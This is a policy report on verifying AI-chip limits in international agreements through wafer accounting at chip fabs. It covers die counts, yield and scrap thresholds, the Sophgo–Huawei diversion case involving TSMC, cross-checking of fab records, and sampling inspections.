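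Sometimes the missing material really has gone to the wrong place. In 2005 the operator of the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England discovered that a broken pipe had leaked dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The safeguards staff noticed first, because a shipper-receiver difference looked wrong, but by then the leak had gone on for about eight months.

### Converting chips into wafers

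Suppose the parties to an AI agreement decide that 100,000 secret AI chips would matter. To convert that into wafers, a verifier needs to know how many dies fit on one. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die area. The second term allows for the dies that the wafer's round edge cuts through. It equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

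Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that many proposals use as a unit of computing power, has a processor die of 814 mm². For a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. If 60 per cent of them work, each wafer supplies about 38 working dies, and 100,000 would take about 2,600 wafers. A plant that starts 50,000 wafers a month starts 600,000 a year, so the secret chips would use about 0.4 per cent of them.

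The formula is approximate. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) tested several versions against exact counts for dies of different sizes and shapes. TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis company, offers a calculator that also allows for the unusable rim of the wafer, the gaps where the saw cuts and the space for test circuits. With a 3 mm rim, the H100 figure falls from 63 to 60. AnySilicon, a website for chip designers, recommends getting the final number from the foundry, and a verifier with access to the fab could do the same. An error of a few per cent hardly matters for setting a threshold, because yield is much more uncertain.

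Many newer AI chips need more silicon. Nvidia's B200 joins two processor dies, each close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. If each die is 800 mm², 64 fit on a wafer. Making 100,000 chips takes 200,000 working dies. The table shows how many wafers that requires at different yields, with the share of the plant's annual starts in brackets.

| Yield | 100,000 chips with one 814 mm² die | 100,000 chips with two 800 mm² dies |
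|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 4,000 (0.7%) | 7,800 (1.3%) |
| 60 per cent | 2,600 (0.4%) | 5,200 (0.9%) |
| 80 per cent | 2,000 (0.3%) | 3,900 (0.7%) |

These figures assume that every package works. If 5 per cent of the two-die packages fail, the figure of 5,200 wafers rises to about 5,500. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip production, includes both packaging yield and die yield when it converts chip counts into wafer counts.

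A verifier is safer assuming a high yield. One who assumes 40 per cent will look for 4,000 missing wafers, but a fab that gets 80 per cent could make the 100,000 single-die chips from 2,000. Nvidia also sells H100s with some sections switched off, so a die can have defects and still be usable.

Splitting each chip into smaller dies can reduce the number of wafers further. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−D×S), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and S is the area of the die. A 60 per cent yield on an 814 mm² die implies about 0.06 defects per square centimetre. If the same silicon were split into four equal dies, about 300 would fit on a wafer and about 88 per cent would work. That is enough for 66 four-die chips per wafer instead of 38 single-die ones, so 100,000 chips would take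 only about 1,500 wafers. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the dies need extra circuitry to communicate and some packages would fail.

The 100,000 chips contain 81.4 million mm² of silicon, enough to cover about 1,150 wafers completely. Dies with the same total area could not come from fewer wafers, however they were arranged, so a cautious verifier might start from 1,150 instead of 2,600.

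### An exact count with a moving threshold

Counting error is a much smaller problem for a wafer account than for a plutonium balance. If the fab's tracking system missed one wafer in 10,000, which is probably pessimistic, it would miss 60 of 600,000 wafers in a year, or about 2 per cent of the 2,600-wafer threshold. At Rokkasho, the error is about 1,000 per cent of the plutonium threshold. If wafer counts were as imprecise as plutonium measurements, the error would be 6,000 wafers, enough for about 227,000 H100s.

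The threshold itself is the harder part. Bomb designs vary, but the IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium for all of them. An operator can plan around that number, and inspectors can compare plants and years with one another. A fixed number of wafers would go out of date quickly. These are the figures for three generations of Nvidia chip, all at 60 per cent yield:

| Chip | Process | Wafers for 100,000 chips | Wafers for computing power equal to 100,000 H100s |
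|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 2,700 | 8,500 |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| B200 (2024) | 5 nm class | 5,200 | 2,300 |

The last column uses Nvidia's ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, by which an A100 does about a third as much work as an H100 and a B200 about 2.3 times as much. Measured by computing power, the threshold is slightly lower for the B200 than for the H100, because each B200 does more than twice the work. A verifier who counted only chips would conclude that the threshold had doubled.

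Computing power is the better basis, since that is what most agreements would limit. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that two AI chips can need very different amounts of advanced manufacturing capacity, depending on die size and yield. A treaty could fix the limit in H100-equivalents and have a technical body recalculate the number of wafers for each process and design. The body would need to repeat the calculation whenever a much better chip appeared, and the fab would have a commercial reason to keep its yields secret.

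A wafer threshold should be based on how many wafers would be dangerous, even if the accounts then turn out to be unable to detect a loss of that size. The IAEA once based a standard on what its accounts could detect. Lyman recounts that it recognised that it couldn't detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium at large plants, and adopted a looser standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements could achieve rather than on how much plutonium a bomb needs. The term had disappeared from the agency's inspection criteria by 1991. Some people regarded this as a tightening of standards, while Lyman suspected that it also helped to hide how poor the measurements were.

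### Scrap, test wafers and yield

The invented fab in the first section scrapped 400 of the 20,000 wafers it started, or 2 per cent. At the same rate, a plant starting 50,000 a month would scrap 12,000 a year, more than four times the threshold of 2,600 wafers needed for 100,000 H100s. The 2 per cent is an assumption, but ordinary scrap at a plant of this size would exceed the threshold at any rate above about one wafer in 230.

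Inspectors don't need to see every scrapped wafer destroyed. If they confirm that 78 per cent of the 12,000 were destroyed, the rest could supply no more than about 100,000 H100s at 60 per cent yield. With the cautious threshold of 1,150 wafers, they would have to confirm about 90 per cent.

Inspectors could concentrate on wafers that the fab rejects near the end of production, because a wafer that breaks after ten layers holds no working chips. A plant that scrapped an unusual number of nearly finished AI wafers would need to explain why.

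Test wafers also complicate the count. Fabs run them to check and adjust the machines, and they never become products. Fabs can strip and reuse some of them, so one wafer may enter the line several times. An account therefore has to treat test wafers separately, or a fab could record product wafers as tests. If test wafers made up 5 per cent of the 600,000 starts, there would be 30,000 of them a year, enough silicon for more than a million H100s. Checking that they are test wafers should be fairly easy while they are still in the fab, because a wafer with complete AI processors looks different from one with a few test layers.

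Under-reported yield is a bigger problem because it doesn't affect the wafer balance. Suppose the same plant openly makes H100s on 10,000 wafers a month. Over a year, these wafers hold about 7.6 million dies, of which 4.5 million work at a 60 per cent yield. If the fab reports a yield of 58.7 per cent, it can leave about 100,000 working dies unreported. Yield can easily vary by that much from month to month for legitimate reasons.

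Counting dies instead of wafers wouldn't remove the doubt, because a count doesn't show which dies work. Even when everyone agrees on how many wafers or dies are in the building, the yield is uncertain by about a percentage point on a very large flow, much like the uncertainty at a plutonium plant.

### Wafer numbers for draft agreements

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 38 working dies per wafer, 16 H100s require less than half a wafer, and one wafer could supply two secret clusters of 17 chips, each one chip over the limit. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips from one wafer would have sold for more than $1 million.

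Other proposals limit the speed of a computer system, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). *How to Catch a GPU* lists two of them. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s and ban anything above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the corresponding limits at 10^18 and 10^20. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives the following conversions at 60 per cent yield:

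| Limit | H100s | Wafers | Compared with 12,000 scrapped wafers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 0.4 | 0.004% |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 3 | 0.02% |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 26 | 0.2% |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 265 | 2% |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 2,600 | 22% |

The number of wafers that would matter depends on the arithmetic format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a rule that counted 8-bit operations but kept the same limits would halve the number of wafers.

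Limits on the total computation used to train an AI system don't correspond to any particular number of wafers. The same draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent of their top speed, about 80 H100s, the chips from two wafers, could reach that total in a year. Reaching it in a month would take about 960 H100s, the chips from about 26 wafers. With 16 H100s it would take about five years, which is presumably one reason for setting the limit on unmonitored chips so low.

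A wafer account could realistically support the 10^20 limit, since inspectors could leave a fifth of the scrap unconfirmed and still rule out a violation from that source. For a limit of 10^19, they would have to confirm about 98 per cent of the scrap. For any lower limit, they would in effect need to see every scrapped wafer destroyed, and even then the uncertainty about yield would far exceed the limit.

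Whatever the threshold, they could still investigate every missing wafer, as nuclear inspectors do with a missing fuel assembly. An exact count makes this practical. The threshold would then decide how much scrap they have to confirm and how urgently they respond, and a single lost wafer wouldn't automatically become an international incident.

The choice also depends on what other methods can detect. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites and other methods can find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If someone is hiding them, even data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would take 265 to 2,600 wafers to supply, could escape notice. An account that could reliably detect a loss of 265 wafers would therefore be valuable, because it could reveal that chips for a hidden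 data centre were missing before anyone had to look for the building.

That would cover only new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that on the order of a million existing AI chips may have no traceable owner. These chips left the fabs before any wafer account began. If they were all H100s, they would have come from about 26,000 wafers, about a hundred times the 265-wafer threshold.

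## What a balanced wafer account leaves unknown

A fab can account for every wafer and still make chips that an AI agreement forbids. The account doesn't distinguish wafers the agreement would permit from those it would prohibit. To judge whether the fab has complied, an inspector also needs to know which designs the wafers carry, how they have been processed and who gets the chips. The argument that wafer counting verifies little is based on the fact that the count includes none of this information.

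### One balance, four different months

Suppose the invented fab from the first section declares that 2,000 of the month's 18,500 finished wafers carry an AI processor the size of Nvidia's H100, made on a 5 nm process for a customer that the agreement allows to buy it. It declares that the other 16,500 carry phone processors. At 63 dies per wafer and a 60 per cent yield, the AI wafers hold 75,600 working dies.

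The table compares the declared month with three others that have the same wafer account.

| | As declared | Different design | Different process | Different customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Finished wafers | 18,500 | 18,500 | 18,500 | 18,500 |
| Scrapped wafers | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Added to wafers in process | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
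| Unaccounted for | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finished wafers with AI processors | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Computing power, in H100s | 75,600 | 113,400 | 101,800 | 75,600 |
| Amount that the declared customer gets | 75,600 | 75,600 | 101,800 | 0 |

In the "different design" month, 1,000 of the wafers that the fab declared as phone wafers carry AI processors, which makes 37,800 extra AI chips. If this happened every month for a year, it would add up to 12,000 wafers and about 450,000 chips, more than four times the previous section's threshold of 100,000 secret chips.

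An inspector can tell from the count how many wafers the fab completed, but not what it printed on them. The IAEA calls this problem misuse.

### Wafers at different nodes and stages

In the "different process" month, the fab made its AI wafers at 3 nm instead of 5 nm. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, a chip that takes up an area of 1 at 55 nm takes up 0.035 at 5 nm and 0.026 at 3 nm. A 3 nm wafer therefore holds about 1.35 times as much circuitry as a 5 nm wafer. The table assumes that computing power rises in proportion, which is only roughly true of real chips.

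A treaty might put every process from 7 nm down into a single "advanced" category. TSMC groups them this way when it reports that they brought in 74 per cent of its wafer revenue in 2025. But a 3 nm wafer holds about 1.8 times as much circuitry as a 7 nm one. An inspector who counted "advanced wafers" would record 18,500 finished wafers whether they were all 7 nm or all 3 nm, even though the 3 nm wafers would hold as much circuitry as about 33,400 wafers at 7 nm.

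The inspector also can't tell from the account how soon the wafers still in process will become chips. The fab has 61,100 of them at the end of the month, and the account counts a wafer with one layer the same as a wafer that needs only one more. At 20,000 starts a month, a wafer spends about three months in the fab. If the wafers are spread evenly along the line, about 20,000 should come out in the next month, but if they are bunched near the end, the number could be higher.

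TSMC measures its waste relative to the number of wafers multiplied by the number of mask layers. In 2025, its Taiwanese plants sent out 1.08 kg of waste for each layer of each 300 mm wafer. By that measure, a wafer with 70 layers accounts for about 76 kg of waste and one with 30 layers for about 32 kg. A verifier could use the same unit, wafers multiplied by mask layers, which is close to the count of lithography exposures discussed earlier. It would show how much work the fab had done better than a wafer count does, but it still wouldn't identify the design.

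"Finished" can also mislead, because in a wafer account it means only that a wafer has left the fab, possibly for more processing at another plant. When plutonium moves between plants, nuclear inspectors can compare the two plants' records and calculate a shipper-receiver difference. A wafer account at a single fab includes no records from the receiving plant, so an inspector can establish how many wafers left but not what happened to them next.

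### Equal capacity and different products

Most of the industry data an inspector could buy has the same limitation. The OECD's *The chip landscape* analyses the world's fabs using databases from SEMI and TechInsights, which list capacity in wafer starts per month but don't break it down by process technology. A fab may offer several technologies and use nearly all its capacity for one of them, and the databases wouldn't show which. Two fabs with equal capacity at the same node may therefore be unable to make each other's products.

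The databases even list different nodes for the same business. Samsung's foundry business listed 11 nodes on its website when the OECD checked. SEMI's database had five and TechInsights' had eight, and only 3 nm and 28 nm appeared on all three lists. Some of the difference arises because the TechInsights database covers only fabs that use 300 mm wafers, and many older processes run on smaller ones. That doesn't explain why SEMI listed 9 nm and 11 nm processes that Samsung didn't mention.

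SEMI gives each fab a single feature size, often the smallest it can make. According to the OECD, the same fab could appear as a 40 nm plant in SEMI's data and as a mixture of 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm in TechInsights'. If such a fab started 40,000 wafers a month, divided equally among the four sizes, someone using SEMI's entry would count all of them as 40 nm, when only 10,000 were.

For China, by contrast, the OECD thinks actual capacity is probably higher than its estimates, because Chinese manufacturers have little incentive to publicise their capacity and data providers have sometimes added investments only after the press reported them. The OECD also considers wafer capacity an increasingly inadequate basis for comparing producers, because more products now depend on a particular combination of wafer process and advanced packaging.

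These weaknesses are specific to commercial data. A fab has to know which process each wafer is on to make the chips, so an inspector with access to its tracking system could ask for the breakdown that the databases lack. The gap the OECD found is a bigger obstacle for a government trying to assess a foreign fab that won't admit inspectors.

### When the customer isn't the user

In the last column of the table, the fab makes the chips it declared, in the declared quantity, and delivers them to the company that ordered them, but someone else ends up with them. Even if the production records are accurate and an inspector confirms how many wafers the fab made for that order, the count can't establish who is using the chips.

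Chips normally pass through several companies, so finding one in another company's product isn't suspicious in itself. For example, TSMC makes mobile chips for its customers Qualcomm and MediaTek, which design the chips and supply them to phone makers such as Xiaomi (Taipei Times, 2025).

The main documented case of AI chips reaching a prohibited buyer from a foundry happened through the same arrangement, with a different company as the final recipient.

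### Sophgo's orders and Huawei's chips

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, is on a US restricted trade list. TSMC uses chipmaking equipment that includes American technology, so US export controls bar it from making chips for Huawei even in Taiwan. TSMC has said it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020.

In 2023 and 2024, TSMC produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design firm, according to an August letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), which takes the figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Moolenaar describes Sophgo as a front company for Huawei and writes that it ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei.

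The arrangement came to light because TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then among Huawei's best AI processors, and found a die made by TSMC. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the discovery on 22 October 2024. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to people quoted anonymously in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

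TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities that month. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, Sophgo also sent TSMC a report on its own investigation, intended to show that it had played no part in any transfer.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips at 7 nm or more advanced nodes that could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei. The Taipei Times reports that the US blacklisted 16 Chinese companies at that time, as well as PowerAir, a Singaporean company, after press reports that it might have helped divert TSMC's chips to Huawei.

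According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that nearly 3 million dies matched Sophgo's design and thought they had probably gone to Huawei. The two figures don't strictly conflict, since "more than 2 million" could include nearly 3 million.

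The die figures also fit the value of the orders reasonably well. Assuming a 7 nm wafer cost about $10,000, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and two to three million dies would be 40 to 60 per wafer. The previous section's estimate for the H100 was 38 working dies per wafer, so the figures are plausible if the Sophgo die was somewhat smaller or had a better yield. Fifty thousand wafers is one month's starts at the larger of this report's two invented fabs.

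In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had since found TSMC-made dies in several samples of a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910C.

The Commerce Department has been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo since at least April 2025 but has not publicly penalized the company. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the offending transactions. Claims Journal's sources expected the fine might reach $1 billion or more, which is consistent with doubling the $500 million in wafers. In an August 2026 letter, Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential". TSMC said in its latest annual report that it was cooperating with requests for information.

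The US government also introduced a rule requiring foundries to check advanced chip orders more carefully. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the government tightened that rule on 19 November 2026. The next day, The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customers got US licences. Most Chinese designers would have to use 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

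### What TSMC could have known

Nothing in these reports suggests that TSMC lost track of any wafers. If inspectors had kept a wafer account at its fabs in 2023 and 2024, they would presumably have recorded Sophgo's wafers as started, finished and shipped to a paying customer, and the account would have balanced. The failure concerned what the design was for and who would use the chips.

It is harder to settle how far TSMC was at fault. TSMC warns in its annual report that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can know about who ultimately uses the chips. It adds that export controls often depend on a chip's features or performance, which foundries may not be able to verify independently. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a CSIS analysis by Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas, supports part of this, finding that fabs had substantial difficulty detecting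 when customers misstated a chip's performance.

Heim was less forgiving, arguing that the design was for AI applications and that this alone should have stopped TSMC from making it for a company based in China, particularly given the risk of diversion to Huawei.

TSMC and Lin both have reasons to see the matter from the foundry's side. TSMC's warning comes from the legal-risk section of its annual report, while the company is under investigation, and Lin is a former TSMC lawyer. Still, the two views are partly compatible. A foundry needs a chip's layout to print it, so TSMC had some evidence of what Sophgo's chip was, even if it couldn't measure the finished product's performance. It had much less evidence of where Sophgo would send the chips. If Heim is right, a proper check of the design would have been enough to stop the order without anyone discovering Huawei's involvement.

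The case also shows the limits of relying on teardowns. TechInsights found the die after TSMC had been filling Sophgo's orders for many months, and could do so only because it had obtained a Huawei processor. If a government installed all its secret chips in a guarded data centre, outside analysts would have none to take apart.

### How far the argument reaches

A wafer count alone can't establish what a fab made, and the Sophgo case is good evidence that this matters in practice. The count is still useful because a teardown can identify a chip's design and manufacturer but can't reveal how many others exist. After TechInsights' discovery led investigators to Sophgo's design, TSMC's production records were the obvious place to find out how many wafers carried it. Without reliable records, there could have been anywhere from a few hundred to several million of the same die. Public estimates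 presumably differ because outsiders have seen so little of those records.

A similar objection applies to nuclear accounting. The invented enrichment plant's books balanced whether it made reactor fuel or weapons material, but inspectors still use the balance to establish how much material their enrichment measurements must cover. A wafer count could serve the same purpose. The fab finished 18,500 wafers in each of the four months in the table, so an inspector who distrusts every other declaration still knows that each month's AI chips came from at most 18,500 wafers.

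If an agreement requires an advanced fab to stop all production, a wafer count is almost enough to verify compliance. If the fab has started no wafers and has none left in process, it can't have made AI chips, whatever designs its customers have sent it. Inspectors would still have to make sure that they were seeing the whole factory, but they wouldn't need to inspect designs or customer contracts.

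The Sophgo case is weaker support for counting wafers than it may seem. The production count wasn't the problem there, but TSMC had no known reason to falsify it. The public evidence suggests that a customer misled the foundry. Under an AI treaty, the fab's operator or its government might want to cheat, and would then have a motive to falsify the wafer records too. The case can't show how reliable a count would be under those conditions.

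How much the missing information matters depends on what the agreement restricts. If governments cap the world's total production of AI chips and don't care who owns them, the "different customer" month breaks no rule, because the fab has made the 75,600 chips it declared. Under controls like those on Huawei, the same month is the most serious violation in the table. An inspector would need to know the design of each wafer to enforce a cap on the number of chips, and would also need to know whether the wafer was made at 5 nm or 3 nm to enforce a cap on computing power.

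## Adding design, process-step and customer information

A fab already records most of the information a wafer count leaves out. Its computers have to track which design goes on each wafer, which process the wafer follows and which customer ordered it, or the fab couldn't make the right chips. With access to those records, an inspector could tell apart the four months in the previous section, which all had the same wafer balance.

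The fab writes the records, and under an AI treaty the fab or its government might be cheating. An inspector therefore needs to test each record against something the fab doesn't control.

### The records and who holds them

| Record or check | What it shows | Who holds it | How someone could falsify it | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask register | Which designs the fab can print | Fab, and any outside mask maker | Keep a duplicate mask set off the register | The chip's layout |
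| Lithography logs | How many wafers each mask printed | Fab; the toolmaker may have some data | Relabel a mask or edit the log | Production volumes and machine settings |
| Factory tracking data | Each wafer's process, stage and product code | Fab | Enter a false product code | Process recipes and yields |
| Sampled wafers or dies | What is physically on the wafer | Fab, until inspectors choose the sample | Keep some wafers out of the sample | The chip's layout |
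| Packaging and HBM records | How many AI chips someone assembled | Packagers and memory makers | Under-report, or use a secret packager | Product plans and supply deals |
| Customer checks | Who ordered the chips and why | Foundry, customer and government | Order through a front company | Customer lists and order sizes |

Masks are a good place to start because a fab has far fewer mask sets than wafers and can't print an AI chip without one. An inspector could look at each layout file once and then keep only its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes completely if anyone alters the file. At later visits, the fab would recalculate the hash in front of the inspector. The hash wouldn't prove that the physical mask matches the file, so somebody would also have to compare the two.

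Making a secret mask set would involve a fair number of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) reports an interview with someone experienced in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks. Software enforces the approvals, several people sign off and the process leaves a paper trail. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work for claims about chip production, and interviewers could ask specifically about secret mask sets. A government could respond by using only a small group of vetted staff.

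Lithography logs record how many passes were made with each mask. At 70 passes per wafer, a plant that starts 600,000 wafers a year needs 42 million passes. The 2,600 wafers that could supply 100,000 secret H100s need 182,000 of them, or 0.4 per cent. If the fab deleted those passes from its logs, an inspector with an independent counter on each machine would see the gap. A power meter would have to be accurate to a few tenths of a per cent to reveal the same gap. Neither instrument would help if the fab logged the passes under the wrong mask.

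The tracking data add each wafer's process and production stage to the count, so an inspector could distinguish 3 nm wafers from 5 nm ones, and wafers with one layer from those that are nearly finished.

### Checking the records against one another

Suppose the plant prints AI processors on 2,600 wafers and records them as phone wafers. The wafer account still balances. But a wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 mm² each, or 63 H100 dies. The plant tests every die, so to support the false entry it would have to invent about 1.7 million test results, with believable patterns of defects.

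The phone company's books should also show about 1.5 million working processors from those wafers, but it never received them. The fab could ask the phone company to lie as well, or it could list the wafers as scrap, which would subject them to the checks on scrap. Either option requires another accomplice or another false record.

Baker argues that compulsory reports are useful even when a state lies in them, because detailed lies are easier to disprove. One example is Syria, which the IAEA concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral. Syria said the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

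Packaging and HBM records can be used in the same way. A memory maker's HBM sales should match the declared output of AI chips. Each H100 has five working stacks of HBM, so 100,000 secret H100s would need 500,000 stacks. A packager's receipts should likewise match the fab's shipments. Nuclear inspectors make a similar comparison between what one plant sent and what another received. These comparisons are weaker where one government controls the fab, the packager and the memory maker, or where the secret chip uses another kind of memory.

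### How many wafers inspectors would need to examine

Comparing records shows only whether they are consistent with each other. Inspectors have to examine some of the wafers to find out what is on them.

If M of a fab's N wafers carry undeclared AI chips, the chance that one wafer chosen at random is innocent is 1 − M/N. The chance that n such wafers are all innocent is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. An inspector who wants a probability p of finding at least one sets this equal to 1 − p and solves for n, which gives the formula that Baker uses for AI chips:

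n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

For M = 2,600, N = 600,000 and p = 0.9, the answer is about 530 wafers a year, or ten a week. (The IAEA formula in the first section, which assumes that inspectors never draw the same item twice, gives almost the same figure.) A 90 per cent chance is roughly what the IAEA aims for with the most sensitive nuclear material. Smaller violations take much more work:

| Undeclared wafers among 600,000 | H100s they could supply at 60 per cent yield | Wafers to inspect for a 90 per cent chance |
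|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 100,000 | 530 |
| 265 | 10,000 | 5,200 |
| 26 | 1,000 | 53,000 |

Spreading the violation over several fabs wouldn't help the violator much. If 20 plants of this size each made 130 of the 2,600 wafers, inspectors would still need about 530 wafers from each plant, or 10,600 in total. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, so 10,600 is manageable, though examining a wafer takes more work than checking a seal.

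The calculation assumes that every wafer has an equal chance of selection. The wafer count is valuable here because inspectors need a complete list to draw from. If the fab left 2,600 wafers off the list, a sample of any size drawn from it would miss them.

The chance of detection also depends on when inspectors visit. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so if the fab started all 2,600 in one month, an inspector who came once a year would miss them about three times in four. Inspecting 133 wafers on each of four visits a year would restore the chance of detection to about 90 per cent. A fab that knew the dates could make sure the AI wafers had hardly any pattern on them when the inspectors arrived, which is a reason for random, short-notice visits.

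Inspectors could instead sample finished wafers at the loading dock. Adapting an IAEA practice, Baker suggests that data centres and chip stores should hold chips for a minimum time between receiving and shipping them, so that operators can't claim that a chip chosen for inspection has just left. A two-day minimum at a fab would keep about 3,300 finished wafers available to sample.

It is better to choose a wafer at random and examine one die from it than to sample single dies from the whole output, since a production wafer normally carries one design throughout. Phone dies outnumber AI dies so heavily that inspectors sampling from the whole output would need about 5,400 dies for the same 90 per cent chance. If the examination is destructive, choosing by wafer also destroys only one die from each wafer sampled.

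Sampling dies is useful for detecting false yields, though. The plant in the earlier example hid about 100,000 working H100 dies a year by reporting a yield of 58.7 per cent instead of 60, so it would have to list them among about 3.1 million rejects. After a saw cuts up a wafer, the packager picks the good dies off a sticky film and leaves the bad ones behind, so a listed reject that someone has taken leaves a gap. Checking about 70 listed rejects, chosen at random, would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. The fab or packager would have to keep the films until inspectors had seen them, and a careful cheat would fill the gaps with real rejects. Even so, this would be much cheaper than trying to establish the true yield to within a percentage point.

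### Whether inspectors can recognise an AI chip

The sampling formula also assumes that inspectors will recognise any AI wafer they pick up. If they recognise only half of them, the required sample rises from 530 to about 1,060, and if they recognise none, no sample is large enough.

The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contain two statements about this that seem to conflict. One is that it is difficult to discern a chip's function and capabilities from outward characteristics. The other is that AI chips are "easily differentiated" from others, such as smartphone chips, by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Both are reasonable, but at different stages of production:

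| Stage | What an inspector could use | How easy it is to recognise an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafer | Nothing | Impossible |
| First layers etched | Size of the repeated pattern; blocks of circuitry in a microscope image | Possible, with images |
| Finished wafer | Die size by eye; full layout by microscope | Fairly easy with images, unreliable without them |
| Packaged chip | HBM stacks beside the processor, visible by X-ray or after opening the package | Usually easy |
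| Working chip | Measured speed | Easiest |

HBM can't be used to identify a processor wafer, because manufacturers don't attach it to the processor until packaging. Before then, only the circuits on the die distinguish an AI chip from other chips.

Die size is a useful first clue, because a wafer with 63 dies is easy to tell from one with 640. But processors for ordinary servers and chips for network switches can be large too, and a cheat could divide an AI processor into smaller dies. The presence of matrix circuits isn't enough to identify an AI processor either, because many phone processors include some. An inspector would look at how much of the die they occupy. The H100's die repeats one computing block 144 times, while a phone processor has a much more varied layout.

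According to the draft agreement's notes, there is also no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. For data centres, the draft avoids the problem by limiting the total computing power in one place, however the chips are classified. That works for finished chips with known speeds, but an inspector looking at a half-made wafer would have to estimate the chips' speed from their layout, which takes more expertise.

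US policy already requires performance tests for some finished chips. Since January 2026, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, has allowed certain chip exports to China only if independent testing in the United States confirms the chips' stated performance. A treaty inspector could use similar tests on packaged chips, but the tests would not cover chips that never reach the laboratory.

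The most thorough way to check a wafer against its declared design is to strip a die layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers doing this to a random sample of chips. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so inspectors might work on several copies at once, each stripped to a different depth. This method would be expensive, and it destroys the samples.

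Baker and his co-authors need that much detail because they want to detect hidden backdoors, which could involve a tiny part of the circuit. An inspector who only wants to distinguish an AI processor from a phone processor could probably use one or two layers at low magnification. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, and engineers already use it to photograph circuits from the back of a chip. Inspectors might be able to check whole wafers this way without damaging them, but someone would need to test the method on real production wafers and against deliberately disguised designs.

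### Whose secrets an inspection would expose

A nuclear inspector can measure the enrichment of uranium without learning how the plant's centrifuges work, but an inspector who photographs a die sees the product that the designer sells. The layout belongs to the designer, the recipes and yields belong to the foundry, and competitors would want to know the order sizes. A foundry can't disclose all of this on its customers' behalf, and most phone companies would have no stake in an AI treaty.

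States have their own reasons to object. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state believes the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less safe. They regard this as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

Two measures could reduce what inspectors learn. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, checked by both sides, that could run agreed tests on secret data and release only the results. They propose it for AI workloads, but the same arrangement could compare a die image with a registered layout and report only whether they match. Taking the image at low magnification would also help. Infrared light can't resolve individual transistors on an advanced chip, so an infrared photograph good enough to show the main blocks would reveal little about the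 detailed circuitry.

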